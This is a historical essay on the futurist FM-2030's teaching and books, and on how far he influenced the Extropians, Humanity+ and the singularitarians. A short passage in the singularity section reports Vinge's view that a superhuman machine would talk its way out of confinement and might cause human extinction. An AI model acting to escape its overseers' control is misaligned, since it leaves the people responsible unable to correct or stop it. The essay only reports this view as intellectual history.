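# FM-2030's Influence on the Extropians, Transhumanism and Singularitarian Thought

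## What FM-2030 taught, 1966 to 1989

FM-2030 (1930–2000) was an Iranian-American novelist, teacher and futurist who believed that humans would soon overcome their biological limits, including death. He called people already making this transition "transhumans". According to the New York Public Library's guide to his archive, *F. M. Esfandiary / FM-2030 papers* (2013), he was the son of an Iranian diplomat, grew up in Europe and Asia, competed for Iran at the 1948 Olympics, graduated from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and worked for a United Nations commission on Palestine from 1952 to 1954. He then wrote three novels under his original name, F. M. Esfandiary, before turning to futurism around 1970. He had several reasons for changing his name. He would turn 100 in 2030, and he expected his predictions to be commonplace by then. In notebooks excerpted in Bidoun's *The Future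 Takes Forever*, he asked why a man who did not believe in the family should have a family name, or why a man without a nationality should have a national one. He also thought that people change too much to keep one label for life, and said "I am not who I was 10 years ago" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Are You Ready?* (1989).

Accounts differ on when FM-2030 changed his name. Vice dates the change to 1970, but he was still F. M. Esfandiary in June 1981, when the magazine *Future Life* ran the article excerpted in Gizmodo's *Up-Wing Priorities (1981)*, and he filed the legal papers in 1988.

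FM-2030 appears often in histories of transhumanism, the philosophy and movement that supports using science and technology to overcome human biological limits. The philosopher Max More gave the word that sense in 1990, when FM-2030 had been teaching similar ideas for about twenty years. How much the movement took from him is a separate question, which depends on what he taught and when. The same is true of any influence he had on the singularitarians, who expect machines more intelligent than people to cause a break in history and want to make it go well.

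### The courses

FM-2030 said he began teaching in the mid-1960s at New York's New School for Social Research. He told the Los Angeles Times that nobody yet recognised the future as a subject of study and that the school "didn't have a niche" for him, so it listed his course, "Toward New Concepts of the Human", under Social Activism. Twelve students came to the first class, which struck people as "a little weird". He remembered talking even then about solar satellites, tele-democracies and "post-family life styles".

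Archival records suggest a later start. According to the New York Public Library, he joined the New School's continuing education programme in 1969 with a Sociology department course called "Toward a New Concept of Man". The course ran until the autumn of 1975, by then under the heading of futuristics. The dean's office file on him, The New School Archives' *Esfandiary, F. M*, is dated 1969 to 1977. Two sets of institutional papers are better evidence than a recollection twenty years later, so 1969 is the safer date. He may have changed the course title himself. By 1989 he was urging readers to modernise their vocabulary, and "Man" for humanity was the kind of word he would have wanted to drop.

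FM-2030's teaching mixed forecasting with something close to self-help. *Man of the Future*, Alex Mar's profile of him, lists "Cosmic Activism", "the planetization of humanity" and "the drive to physical immortality" among his course topics. A one-day session at the end of the course helped students work out strategies for living through the changes, such as coping with the breakdown of the family or "transcending rootedness".

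From 1979 to 1991, FM-2030 led a seminar called "Major Transformations: The Next 20 Years" at UCLA Extension, the university's adult education arm. In January 1989 he added a five-session course there, "Fast Forward to the Future". The UCLA coordinator, Elizabeth Brooks, hoped it would be "a consciousness-raising course". He also presented his material to professional audiences, including the aerospace company Lockheed, the American Institute of Architects and the University of California's department of plastic surgery.

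### Three books of the 1970s

In *Optimism One* (1970), which is as much about the past as the future, FM-2030 argued that no golden age had ever existed. In his view, the richest aristocrat of ancient Greece or the Renaissance had less comfort, security and freedom of movement than an ordinary worker in a modern community, and history books had hidden this by romanticising a few people at the top. He reasoned that if the present is the best time so far, people who despair about it have their facts wrong.

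William Danks's review *Optimism One; Up-Wingers*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, lists the complaints that the book tries to refute, including the beliefs that modern life is more violent, that machines dehumanise people, that privacy is shrinking and that human nature never improves. FM-2030 wanted "instant universal participation" in decisions, which would do away with government as an institution, and he said that no human problem was irreversible.

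In *Up-Wingers: A Futurist Manifesto* (1973), he turned this outlook into a political position. He argued that left and right disagree about how to arrange life within limits they both accept. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* quotes a passage saying that the "Right-Left establishment" wants an "evolutionary status quo", in which it "simply strives to make life better within this predicament". Up-Wingers, his name for people who look to the future and to space, reject the predicament itself: ageing, death, the fixed human body and confinement to one planet. Down-Wingers look to the earth and the past. He did not have a party in mind. At the end of the manifesto, he renounces office and power and gives his followers two jobs, to inform and inspire people and to launch projects.

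FM-2030 argued that marriage "must go". He wanted shared ownership to replace private possessions, and communities to ban sporting contests. Procreation would become a collective decision, using the healthiest available sex cells, and young people should be encouraged, "perhaps even required", to deposit eggs or sperm at a National Child Center. He also proposed implants for seeing through objects and hearing distant signals, and predicted that immortality was thirty or forty years away.

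Danks had admired *Optimism One* but found the sequel a let-down. The sequel opens with a warning against elaborate plans for the future, yet it told people what they would have to do, whereas the first book had described what they might become free to do. Danks wrote as a libertarian who wanted FM-2030 on his side, and this shows in his remarks on economics, but the inconsistency he found is real. FM-2030 expected government to wither away while also asking for a United Nations Technological Council to plan transport, communications and cybernetic technology.

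*Telespheres* (1977), the last of the three books, offered what FM-2030 called a thoroughly mapped overview of the post-industrial world. Much of its argument, as the prefix "tele-" suggests, is that if people can learn, shop, see a doctor and vote at a distance, then schools, shops and even large cities lose their purpose. Across the three books he forecast that fluid communities would replace the nuclear family, with members free to "link up" or "link out". He wrote in a clipped English he called "Unilang", with few adjectives and commas, because he wanted prose with "the rhythm of electronics".

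### Computers, automation and intelligent machines

Machines appear throughout these books, mostly as a source of plenty. *Up-Wingers* has a chapter on a "Cybernated World of Leisure and Abundance", "cybernation" being a term of the time for computer-controlled automation. FM-2030 held that cybernation came out of modern technology and owed nothing to capitalism or socialism. He wrote that it would "spread abundance without significant redistribution of wealth", because fusion and other new energy sources would leave nothing scarce enough to fight over. Robot-run factories would give people leisure. Danks objected that somebody still has to produce the goods before anyone can enjoy them, and that FM-2030 had said nothing about how.

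He also saw computers as part of the cure for loneliness, which he blamed on the biological fact that people have separate bodies. *Up-Wingers* suggests connecting minicomputers and electrodes to the brain so that people could tap into one another's consciousness at will, "to be alone and to be unalone". He later wrote of "telehumans", whose brains and bodies would be linked at all times to other brains, systems and technologies. He thought that once surgeons could move a living brain into a new body, human or robotic, death would no longer be inevitable.

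In politics, he gave computers an advisory role and left the decisions to people. According to Vice's summary, his 1981 article describes citizens voting on issues by transceiver every week or month, while computers work out the probable consequences of each referendum and broadcast them to the voters.

There is much less on machine intelligence itself. Mar mentions opinion pieces for the *New York Times* in which FM-2030 wrote of a coming "age of intelligent machines". But none of these passages describes a machine that outthinks its makers or designs a better machine, and none presents machines as a danger. His attitude is clearest in *Optimism One*, where he describes the exhilaration of feeling a jet engine's power and says that its thrust must "essentially issue out of me—its human creator". On this view, a machine extends the person who built it, and the person evolves rather than the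 machine.

### What a transhuman is

FM-2030 divided human evolution into two phases. People so far were "animal-humans", products of biological accident. Humans would become "post-animal" beings by redesigning their own biology. The transhuman stands between the two. The word was short for "transitory human", according to Mahmag's *FM2030*, a biographical note written after FM-2030's death. FM-2030 called transhumans the "earliest manifestation of new evolutionary beings". More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* also describes the scheme as a passage from human to posthuman, and adds that FM-2030 never called his ideas "transhumanism".

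The signs by which he recognised a transhuman are a strange collection. According to Mahmag, they were:

- prostheses and plastic surgery
- intensive use of telecommunications
- a cosmopolitan outlook and a life of constant travel
- androgyny
- reproduction with technical help, such as in vitro fertilisation
- absence of religious belief
- rejection of traditional family values

Only some of these alter the body. The rest are habits and opinions, several of which would have fitted a prosperous, well-travelled New Yorker of 1970 with no involvement in science. Their inclusion follows from his premise that the transition has already begun, though it makes the concept easy to mock. If he is right, the first signs should be visible in how people live now, well before anyone becomes posthuman. Including habits and opinions also makes being transhuman a matter of degree, and therefore something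 a person could measure and work at.

Sources disagree about when FM-2030 first used the word "transhuman." Mahmag dates it to his New School classes in 1966, but cites nothing written at the time, and the archives indicate that he began teaching there three years later. Max More traces it to a chapter that FM-2030 contributed to a book in 1972. Only the 1972 date rests on a document from the time, though More does not give the book's title. FM-2030 may well have used the word in class before he published it, but 1972 is the date to use unless a syllabus or a student's notes show an earlier use.

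### Measuring the transition: the 1989 self-tests

*Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) grew out of the courses. FM-2030 had noticed that people love to test themselves, so he built the book around 25 self-tests, each with an essay explaining the answers he preferred. The results rank the reader's rate of growth as slow, moderate or rapid. He thought the average American would rank as slow. He said his students usually did badly at first and then improved because the tests had made them pay attention.

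The first test is "How Updated Is Your Vocabulary?" Its premise is that everyday words give away attitudes, so readers do well if they have dropped the dated term and use the current one. The Los Angeles Times printed these examples:

| Dated term | Preferred term |
|---|---|
| Far East | East Asia |
| foreigner | visitor from another country |
| Third World | developing regions |
| broken home | single-parent home |
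| masses | people |
| test-tube baby | in vitro fertilized baby |

FM-2030 asked what the "Far East" is supposed to be far from. The answer is Europe, so the phrase keeps a colonial viewpoint that "East Asia" avoids. "Third World" is flawed because it sorts countries into advanced and backward camps, when poverty and backwardness exist everywhere. He also gave "foreigner" a low mark, which fits his view that a person's nationality should be obsolete in a world of global travel and telecommunications.

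Other tests cover medicine, politics, religion and technology. The test on humanity gives a score near zero for indifference to violence. While promoting the book on a Cincinnati radio station, FM-2030 took a call from a man who described himself as very religious. FM-2030 asked whether he ate meat, hunted, favoured the death penalty and watched violent sports, and the man said yes to all four. FM-2030 regarded humanity as the basis of religion, so by his standard the caller was a poor example of a religious person.

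The tests arguably measure agreement with FM-2030, which he presented as growth. The vocabulary list does not show that a person who says "East Asia" is any closer to outliving the human body. His opinions had changed little since 1973. In the manifesto he wanted communities to ban competitions, and in the 1989 book he called competitions from the Olympic Games to the Academy Awards wasteful and divisive. But he now gave readers a score and left them to improve it, an approach that suited a classroom better than a manifesto did.

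### What would count as influence

Others shared many of these ideas. Mar notes that in the mid-1960s a Commission on the Year 2000 was already predicting a "post-industrial society" and homes connected to giant central computers for information, shopping and banking. In *The Prospect of Immortality*, Robert Ettinger had by then proposed freezing the dead for later revival. A transhumanist of the 1990s could have hoped to live forever in a networked world without having read FM-2030, so that hope alone is weak evidence of his influence.

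Three kinds of evidence count as documented influence. The first is testimony from people who say they took something from FM-2030. It is the most direct kind, though people can remember a teacher or friend too generously. The second is recorded contact, such as a class, a letter or a joint project. Contact proves that ideas could have passed between two people, but not which ones did. The third is textual borrowing, in which a later writer uses a term or argument that can be traced to his writing. "Up-Winger" is a good marker because he gave the word its meaning. "Transhuman" is a less reliable marker because the biologist Julian Huxley had published a chapter called "Transhumanism" in 1957. According to More, that chapter came to light only years after the modern movement had independently arrived at the same word.

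## From the Los Angeles circle to the Extropians and Humanity+

### Natasha Vita-More and the Los Angeles circle

FM-2030 had a following in Los Angeles before the Extropians existed. Admirers of his book *Up-Wingers* formed a club named after it. Bidoun describes them as mostly science fiction enthusiasts and suburbanites, who went on holiday together and held festivals of the future at Will Rogers State Park. FM-2030 later used the name for a consulting company, Up-Wingers Inc., which ran seminars for executives and advised Hollywood productions on how the future should look.

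The clearest link between this setting and organised transhumanism is the artist and designer Natasha Vita-More, then called Nancie Clark. She came to the subject after an illness: in FUTURES Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, she recalls haemorrhaging in hospital and hearing that she might die, then studying everything she could find on life extension once she was back in the United States. In the 1980s she interviewed people about the future on *TransCentury Update*, her television programme in Los Angeles. Her friend FM-2030 encouraged her to start it, according to *Natasha Vita-More*, an article about her appearance on the London Futurists Podcast.

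According to the same article, however, he opposed her writing the manifesto, and his support for the programme faded as she became more successful. The article suggests that he "disliked having attention drawn away from him by a woman", but this is a guess about his motive, and his side of the story is missing. He is unlikely to have objected to manifestos or movements in general, since his own 1973 manifesto ended by calling the Up-Wingers "a long-range movement". Perhaps he thought of the transhuman as his own subject. The disagreement shows that the two were in contact while she was writing.

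Sources differ on when that was. Vita-More gives 1983. More puts the manifesto around 1982 and a separate "Transhuman Arts Statement" in 1983, whereas a *Transhumanist FAQ* from the period dates the arts statement to 1982. Vita-More's own date is probably the safest. The statement printed in *The Transhumanist Manifesto* (Vita-More, 1983) carries the dates of two versions, 1983 and 1998, without marking which words belong to which. It contains the word "transhumanism", but because the word may have been added in 1998, the statement cannot show that she used it before More defined it in 1990.

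The statement opens with "I am transhuman", followed a few lines later by "I become". Vita-More uses "transhuman" in FM-2030's sense, to mean a living person who has begun to change. He shared her aims of extending life, augmenting intelligence and exploring the universe, but so did many other people. She differs from him on method. His self-tests scored every reader against a single set of preferred answers, while she calls the way people carry out their intentions "a matter of selective individual choice". Her transhumanists are also artists and designers, a role FM-2030 had not given to art.

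Her most direct acknowledgement of him is in an essay that a mailing-list member quoted in *F.M. 2030 and the transhuman(ism) issue* (Grigg, 2001). She defines "transhuman" as an evolutionary transition from being biologically human towards a merger with technology, "as set forth by FM", and credits More with the definition of transhumanism. This is good evidence because she was dividing the credit between two people she knew and had no obvious reason to flatter a man who had opposed her manifesto.

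### Max More and Extropy

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor and studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. In 1987 he moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate at the University of Southern California (USC). There he met Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow, and in 1988 they published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* magazine. Bell had coined "extropy" as a metaphor for growth in intelligence, order, vitality and the capacity to improve, and people who wanted more of it called themselves Extropians.

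More's 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies of life that seek to continue the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits through science and technology, guided by "life-promoting principles and values." Unlike FM-2030, who had described a kind of person, More described a set of beliefs that people could hold without having changed themselves.

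He and Bell founded the Extropy Institute the same year, and its mailing list opened in 1991. The movement was small. *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer* (McClellan, 1995), reported about 360 paying members and another 500 people following the list.

One account, Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*, calls FM-2030 More's colleague at USC and the third founding member of the Extropy Institute, but cites no source for either claim. The first fits badly with the archival record, which has him teaching at UCLA Extension. The second conflicts with Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, which names only More and Bell as founders. Without a founding document that names him, the claim that he was a founder is too weak to use.

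More's own testimony points elsewhere. When FUTURES Podcast asked him about the roots of transhumanism, he separated the influences he could remember from the longer history, which he thought had probably affected him only peripherally. He remembered:

- watching the Apollo 11 landing at the age of five
- Robert Heinlein's novel *Methuselah's Children*, about people with very long lives
- the writer Robert Anton Wilson
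- Saul Kent's book *The Life Extension Revolution*
- superhero comics
- the science magazine *Omni* and its offshoot *Future Life*

FM-2030 does not come up in these answers or in McClellan's profile, for which More talked about his comics, his science fiction and his discovery of libertarianism and life extension.

*Future Life* printed FM-2030's "Up-Wing Priorities" in June 1981, when More was in his late teens. He could have read the article, though what he recalls from the magazine is Wilson on physical immortality and space colonies. He also admitted he was "not really sure" what had set off his interest. He does not remember FM-2030 as a formative influence, but he may have encountered some of the ideas early and forgotten where.

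In his history of the philosophy, by contrast, More gives FM-2030 a prominent place. He groups FM-2030 with Kent and Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, among the people who helped form modern transhumanism, and ranks him as one of the most comprehensive thinkers of the period. He also calls him idiosyncratic, citing the self-tests, and "more literary than academic". Above all, More values how FM-2030's writing and social activity brought out the practical side of the philosophy.

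These two accounts are compatible. More can regard FM-2030 as an important predecessor of the movement without having learned much from him.

The evidence that More read FM-2030 is firmer. In October 1997, More asked the Extropians for suggestions in *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997) and promised that the final version would list only books he had read. That version, published with *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0 (More, 1998), includes *Optimism One*, *Up-Wingers* and *Are You a Transhuman?*, so by his own rule he had read all three by 1998. The 1995 list also had *Telespheres*. Both lists include more nonfiction titles by FM-2030 than by any other author.

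However, none of FM-2030's books is among the ten that More recommended in 1998 as the ones to read first. Those include works by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the novelist Ayn Rand and Wilson. The lists also appeared years after the 1990 essay and do not show when More first read the books.

### FM-2030 on the Extropians' mailing list

By 2000, FM-2030 was a familiar name on the list. In *Re: Improvements (and note)*, posted on 3 July, the novelist Damien Broderick (2000) quoted a talk in which Vita-More described her planned book on "the myths of mortality". She said that FM-2030, More and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were committed to it. Evidently she and FM-2030 were still willing to work together, some seventeen years after he had opposed her manifesto.

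FM-2030 died of pancreatic cancer within the week. In *FM-2030 Undergoing Cryonic Suspension*, Vita-More (2000) told the list that he was being preserved at low temperature in the hope of later revival, and called him a "pioneering transhumanist". Two days later, in *NPR offers sympathetic story about FM-2030* (Morrow, 2000), Bell pointed to a radio obituary. He suggested that anyone who wanted to present "extropian ideas to the media" might benefit from hearing how a friend of FM-2030's had described his work and motives. Bell, one of the two founders of *Extropy*, thus regarded FM-2030's life as a good advertisement for Extropian ideas, but this does not mean he credited FM-2030 with those ideas.

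In an August 2001 post, Grigg, a reader who had never met FM-2030, called him a personal hero and urged the list to read the Up-Winger manifesto as "a precursor to the transhumanism/extropianism of today". FM-2030's books had become hard to find. Grigg's mother had come across *Are You a Transhuman?* in a used bookshop, and Grigg wished someone would make the others available again.

Grigg admired FM-2030 but found More's term easier to accept. Grigg was also happy to be called a transhumanist but would "balk at saying I am transhuman", because people might take a step back. FM-2030 had wanted readers to find out how transhuman they already were.

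### His ideas and the Extropian Principles

In the Extropian Principles, More set out the values that Extropians shared. He published the first version in 1990 and revised it several times. The table compares FM-2030's positions with those in the 1995 and 1998 versions.

| Subject | FM-2030 | Extropian Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | The present is the best age so far, and abundance and immortality are close | The future can be far better if people take charge and create it |
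| Self-transformation | Readers measure their growth against his preferred answers | Each person decides what to change, through experiment and critical thinking |
| State and markets | Government withers away, shared ownership replaces private possessions and a UN council plans technology | Power is decentralised, exchange is voluntary and experts have no central control |
| Family | Marriage "must go", and procreation becomes a collective decision | People form whatever voluntary groupings they prefer |
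| Technology | Machines extend the people who build them and put an end to scarcity | Technology expresses human intellect and will, and people will merge with it |

The closest match is the definition of a transhuman. "We become transhuman only when we have fully integrated these values into our lives", More wrote in the 1995 version, and he described this as "rising above outmoded human beliefs and behaviors". Technology would later turn these transhumans into posthumans. This is FM-2030's scheme, in which attitudes and habits change before bodies do, and More shared his scorn for the outmoded. More probably borrowed the idea, since he cited four of FM-2030's books in the same document, but he did not give a source for the passage.

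The 1998 version drops the passage and describes humans in general as "a transitional stage standing between our animal heritage and our posthuman future". FM-2030 had also placed humanity between an animal past and a "post-animal" future, but the 1998 version no longer treats the transhuman as a separate stage. At least one Extropian had made that distinction in 1995. Romana Machado, a programmer and prominent member of the movement, told McClellan that she was not yet thinking about being posthuman, "just thinking about being transhuman".

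FM-2030 and More both argue for optimism by pointing to rising living standards and faster discovery, and both treat gloom as a habit to break. They differ in how certain they are about the future. In a lecture on longevity, FM-2030 offered "an absolute guarantee" that anyone still alive in fifty years would live forever. More set no dates, and he warned in the Principles against faith in a better future, which he thought made people passive. His "practical optimism" is a rule for how to act, so a missed date can't refute it.

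More and FM-2030 differed most sharply over politics. More wrote in both versions that he had "no use for the technocratic idea" of central control by self-proclaimed experts, which is what FM-2030's United Nations Technological Council would have been. They also disagreed about property. More told McClellan that private owners would take better care of the oceans and the air.

The Extropians' politics also has well-documented sources other than FM-2030. The 1995 principle of "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements can emerge without a planner, came from the economist Friedrich Hayek, whose face *Extropy* put on a mock banknote that year. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* notes that the magazine's list of topics included libertarian politics from the first issue. *The Extropian Creed* traces More's outlook to a mixture of Rand's individualism and Friedrich Nietzsche's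 philosophy. The only echo of FM-2030 here is More's 1998 remark that Extropians are "neither conservatives nor radicals", but many people who dislike both political camps have said something similar.

The Principles contain little about the family, but some Extropians lived much as FM-2030 recommended. Machado shared a house with two partners and described herself as non-monogamous, and More told McClellan that trying non-traditional ways of living was very Extropian. However, they regarded such arrangements as experiments that individuals were free to make. FM-2030 expected everyone to give up marriage, and his suggestion that the young might have to deposit sex cells would be coercion under the Principles.

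More's description of technology as "a natural extension and expression of human intellect and will" resembles a passage in *Optimism One* where FM-2030 describes feeling a jet engine's thrust as his own, but the idea is too common to prove that FM-2030 influenced him. The evidence links the particular technologies that excited the Extropians to other people. More reviewed Moravec's *Mind Children* in the second issue of *Extropy*, according to the contents list in Reboil's *Extropy*, and in his history he singles out Drexler's vision of nanotechnology as especially influential.

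The two groups also resembled each other in style. FM-2030 considered "FM + 1" and "FM Positive" before choosing his new name, and the Extropians included a Mark Plus and a Jay Prime Positive. They greeted one another with "Upward and Outward!" and a handshake that ended with the arms in the air. The names and greeting may echo the Up-Wingers, but More explained his own new name as a reminder "always to improve, never to be static" and did not mention anyone else's. The term "Up-Wingers" appears in the Principles only as the title of a book. At least one Extropian, Mark Plus, probably followed FM-2030's work, since a reader of that name sent Gizmodo the 1981 *Future Life* article.

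### The World Transhumanist Association and Humanity+

In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) to bring together transhumanists of all political views and make transhumanism academically respectable. The association's revised *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003) lists Bostrom's post at Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy on its title page. It defines transhumanism partly as the study of the promise and dangers of new technologies.

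FM-2030 was an awkward predecessor for such a project because he wrote manifestos and quizzes, and Bostrom did not accept his signs of transhumanity. But the broader movement was more open to some of his politics than the Extropians were. Max More observes that left-leaning transhumanists became as prominent as libertarians, and that some of them favour a form of world government. He does not credit FM-2030 with this change.

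The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008 and became the movement's central organisation after the Extropy Institute closed. Its website has the fullest official account of where the word "transhuman" came from, in a note to Vita-More's manifesto. The note lists Dante, Eliot, Huxley and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, then credits FM-2030 with outlining "an evolutionary transhuman future" in his New School classes. Next it lists the psychologist Abraham Maslow and Ettinger, and then FM-2030 again for his three books of the 1970s. The older *Transhumanist FAQ* gives FM-2030 more credit, acknowledging that others had used the word but saying that he expressed "the actual concept of transhuman as an evolutionary transition".

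The two histories disagree about when he published that concept. Both refer to his closing chapter in a book about women in the year 2000, presumably the chapter that More mentions without a title. The FAQ dates the book to 1972, as More does, but Vita-More's note gives 1974. If she is right, Ettinger's *Man into Superman* (1972) used the word "transhuman" before that chapter appeared, and FM-2030's claim depends on the meaning he gave the word.

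The Humanity+ account is also less independent than it looks. Vita-More, who became the organisation's executive director, wrote the note, and More wrote the longer history on the same website. They were a couple by 1995, when McClellan visited their apartment. Both accounts date FM-2030's transhuman teaching to 1966, three years before the New School's records show him on its staff. Their agreement on 1966 should not count as two separate confirmations.

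## Whether his ideas reached the singularitarians

The singularitarian movement developed on the Extropians' mailing list, but its central idea, the technological singularity, has separate origins. The idea is usually traced from Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of John von Neumann, through I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity".

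### The argument for a singularity

In the obituary *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life" seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam did not mention intelligent machines in this passage. Of the three texts, his is the closest to FM-2030, who also expected technology and ways of living to change together, but the passage is a single sentence with no supporting argument.

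The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the argument. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

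Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth also requires that each generation of machines improve on the last by a worthwhile amount. The speed of the process depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first took two years and every later one took half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns would fit into four years. Real machines would presumably run into physical limits first.

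Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to Good's argument. In a 1983 column for *Omni*, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". He made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between computers and their users, or biological improvements to the brain.

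Vinge also described how the argument could fail. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, progress in computing would level off and the runaway would never start. People would have very powerful machines, and the period might look like a golden age, but progress would end.

### People who change and machines that improve

FM-2030 expected people to redesign themselves through technology and new habits and values. In Good's argument, people do not have to change, because the machines make the improvements and can continue without them.

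FM-2030 also saw a machine as an extension of its builder, whereas Vinge thought that a machine of Good's kind would no more be a tool of people than people are tools of rabbits. He counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and doubted that anyone could keep such a machine confined, since a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He expected a future without superhuman intelligence to bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", a phrase that fits the leisure society in *Up-Wingers* fairly well.

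No known account of FM-2030's books mentions an equivalent of Good's self-improving machine, though a search of the complete texts could still find one, most likely in the chapter on cybernation in *Up-Wingers*.

FM-2030's closest idea to those of the singularitarians was linking brains to computers and to one another. Vinge called this route "Intelligence Amplification" and thought it might well be easier than building a superhuman mind from scratch. Both men expected linked minds to become less separate. FM-2030 hoped this would cure loneliness, while Vinge foresaw pieces of a self being copied and merged, which he found strange even in the best case. If enhanced people used their new abilities to enhance themselves further, FM-2030's future would contain a loop like Good's, but he is not known to have made that argument. Vinge credited the idea of a brain link to science fiction, citing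 a Poul Anderson story from 1962 and his own "Bookworm, Run!" from 1966. Both stories came out before *Up-Wingers*, so Vinge did not need FM-2030 for the idea.

### Who coined "singularitarian"

The word "singularitarian" came from Mark Plus, the Extropian who probably also sent Gizmodo FM-2030's 1981 article. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who made the word known, said so in a statement quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term. He recalled that Plus "didn't do much with it", so he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it. Yudkowsky's testimony is good evidence because he had no obvious reason to credit someone else with a word he had taken over.

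It is less certain when Plus coined "Singularitarian". More (2001), in a lexicon of Extropian vocabulary, dates Plus's "evoluture", an organism produced by evolution, to June 1991, so Plus was inventing words by then. Plus must have coined "Singularitarian" before 5 April 1999, perhaps years before, because Yudkowsky used it that day in *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a new mailing list to the Extropians.

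Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, quoted an earlier definition that he said was not his own and that presumably came from Plus. It covered anyone who advocated the idea that "technological progress will cause a singularity in human history". FM-2030 might almost have qualified. Yudkowsky narrowed the word to people who think it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who work to that end. He treated four principles as part of the definition:

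- **Singularity:** adherents may disagree about what the event will be like, but the idea shapes how they think.
- **Activism:** they look for ways to bring it about, and create opportunities where none exist.
- **Ultratechnology:** they regard it as a natural event that people cause with technology, whatever religious meaning they may privately see in it.
- **Globalism:** they want it for humanity as a whole and are willing to share the fate of everyone else.

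Five further principles described typical adherents without binding them. Among other things, singularitarians hoped for endless growth for every human being, recognised no leader's authority and did not try to suppress one another's technologies. Yudkowsky accordingly opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology, although he expected it to cause a short, planet-wide war and wanted AI to arrive first.

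Yudkowsky's scale for grading activism recalls FM-2030's self-tests. He gave 25% for helping when a chance comes up, 50% for looking for chances and 80% for planning and creating them. But he was measuring work towards one event, whereas FM-2030 scored a whole way of life. Yudkowsky also insisted that greater-than-human intelligence required "a hardware improvement, not just a new personal philosophy". Most of FM-2030's signs of a transhuman, such as constant travel and rejecting traditional family values, would not have met that requirement.

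### What Vinge, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil wrote about him

FM-2030 does not appear in Vinge's 1993 essay or its list of thirty sources, nor in the main text of Yudkowsky's *Principles*. This does not show that the singularitarians ignored him, because the search did not cover Vinge's other writing, Yudkowsky's many posts or the books of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity.

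Yudkowsky's silence may also have been partly tactical. In a post of 30 November 1996, he asked the Extropians to help him write a form letter that would present their ideas briefly and attractively. A reply quotes his advice to avoid the word "Extropian" where possible, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He might have avoided mentioning FM-2030 because that name, too, could suggest a cult.

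Yudkowsky's statements about his sources point to Vinge. In the *Principles*, he quoted the paragraph in Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* where he first met the word "singularity". This agrees with his account from some three years earlier, in 1996, when he traced his first encounter to Vinge's postscript to "Bookworm, Run!", a story reprinted in that collection.

Kurzweil has a thin recorded connection with FM-2030. In 2000 both men were committed to Vita-More's planned book on mortality, but that does not show that they discussed the singularity or even met.

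Bostrom described FM-2030's work at some length in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). But he traced the singularity through von Neumann, Good and Vinge, and discussed FM-2030 separately, among the early grassroots transhumanists. Bostrom would have been well placed to notice a connection, so his account is better evidence against one than any single singularitarian's silence about FM-2030.

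### The route through the Extropians

FM-2030 could also have influenced singularitarians who never read him, if extropians took up his ideas and passed them on through the mailing list.

The beginning of this route is well documented. In the lexicon he first compiled in the early 1990s, More credited FM-2030 with the terms "transhuman" and "posthuman", but gave his own definitions of both. He also credited him with "deanimalize", meaning to replace animal organs with durable artificial ones, and "biological fundamentalism", a conservatism that resists altering the human body. Because More acknowledged these borrowings, they are stronger evidence than the resemblance between FM-2030's transhuman and the one in the *Extropian Principles*. In the same lexicon, More credited "singularity" to Vinge.

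Yudkowsky wrote that singularitarianism took its intellectual heritage from "transhumanism and Extropianism", including their individualism and distrust of authority. Extropians debated Vinge's idea at length in September 1998, when the programmer Hal Finney (1998) examined the claim that humans could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand humans. In April 1999, Yudkowsky opened a separate list for people who wanted to act. Its charter excluded "futuristic debate" and limited members to specific efforts to bring about the singularity as fast as possible.

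Several people connected FM-2030 with the singularitarians. Plus coined the singularitarians' name and probably followed FM-2030's work. Grigg, who called FM-2030 a personal hero in 2001, had suggested around 2000 that believers in the singularity call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told Grigg to "wash out your mouth with soap" and to read the *Principles*. The *Transhumanist FAQ* lists Yudkowsky, More and Vita-More among the people whose work inspired it, and credits FM-2030 with the concept of the transhuman. Yudkowsky very probably knew FM-2030's name, then, though he may not have read the books.

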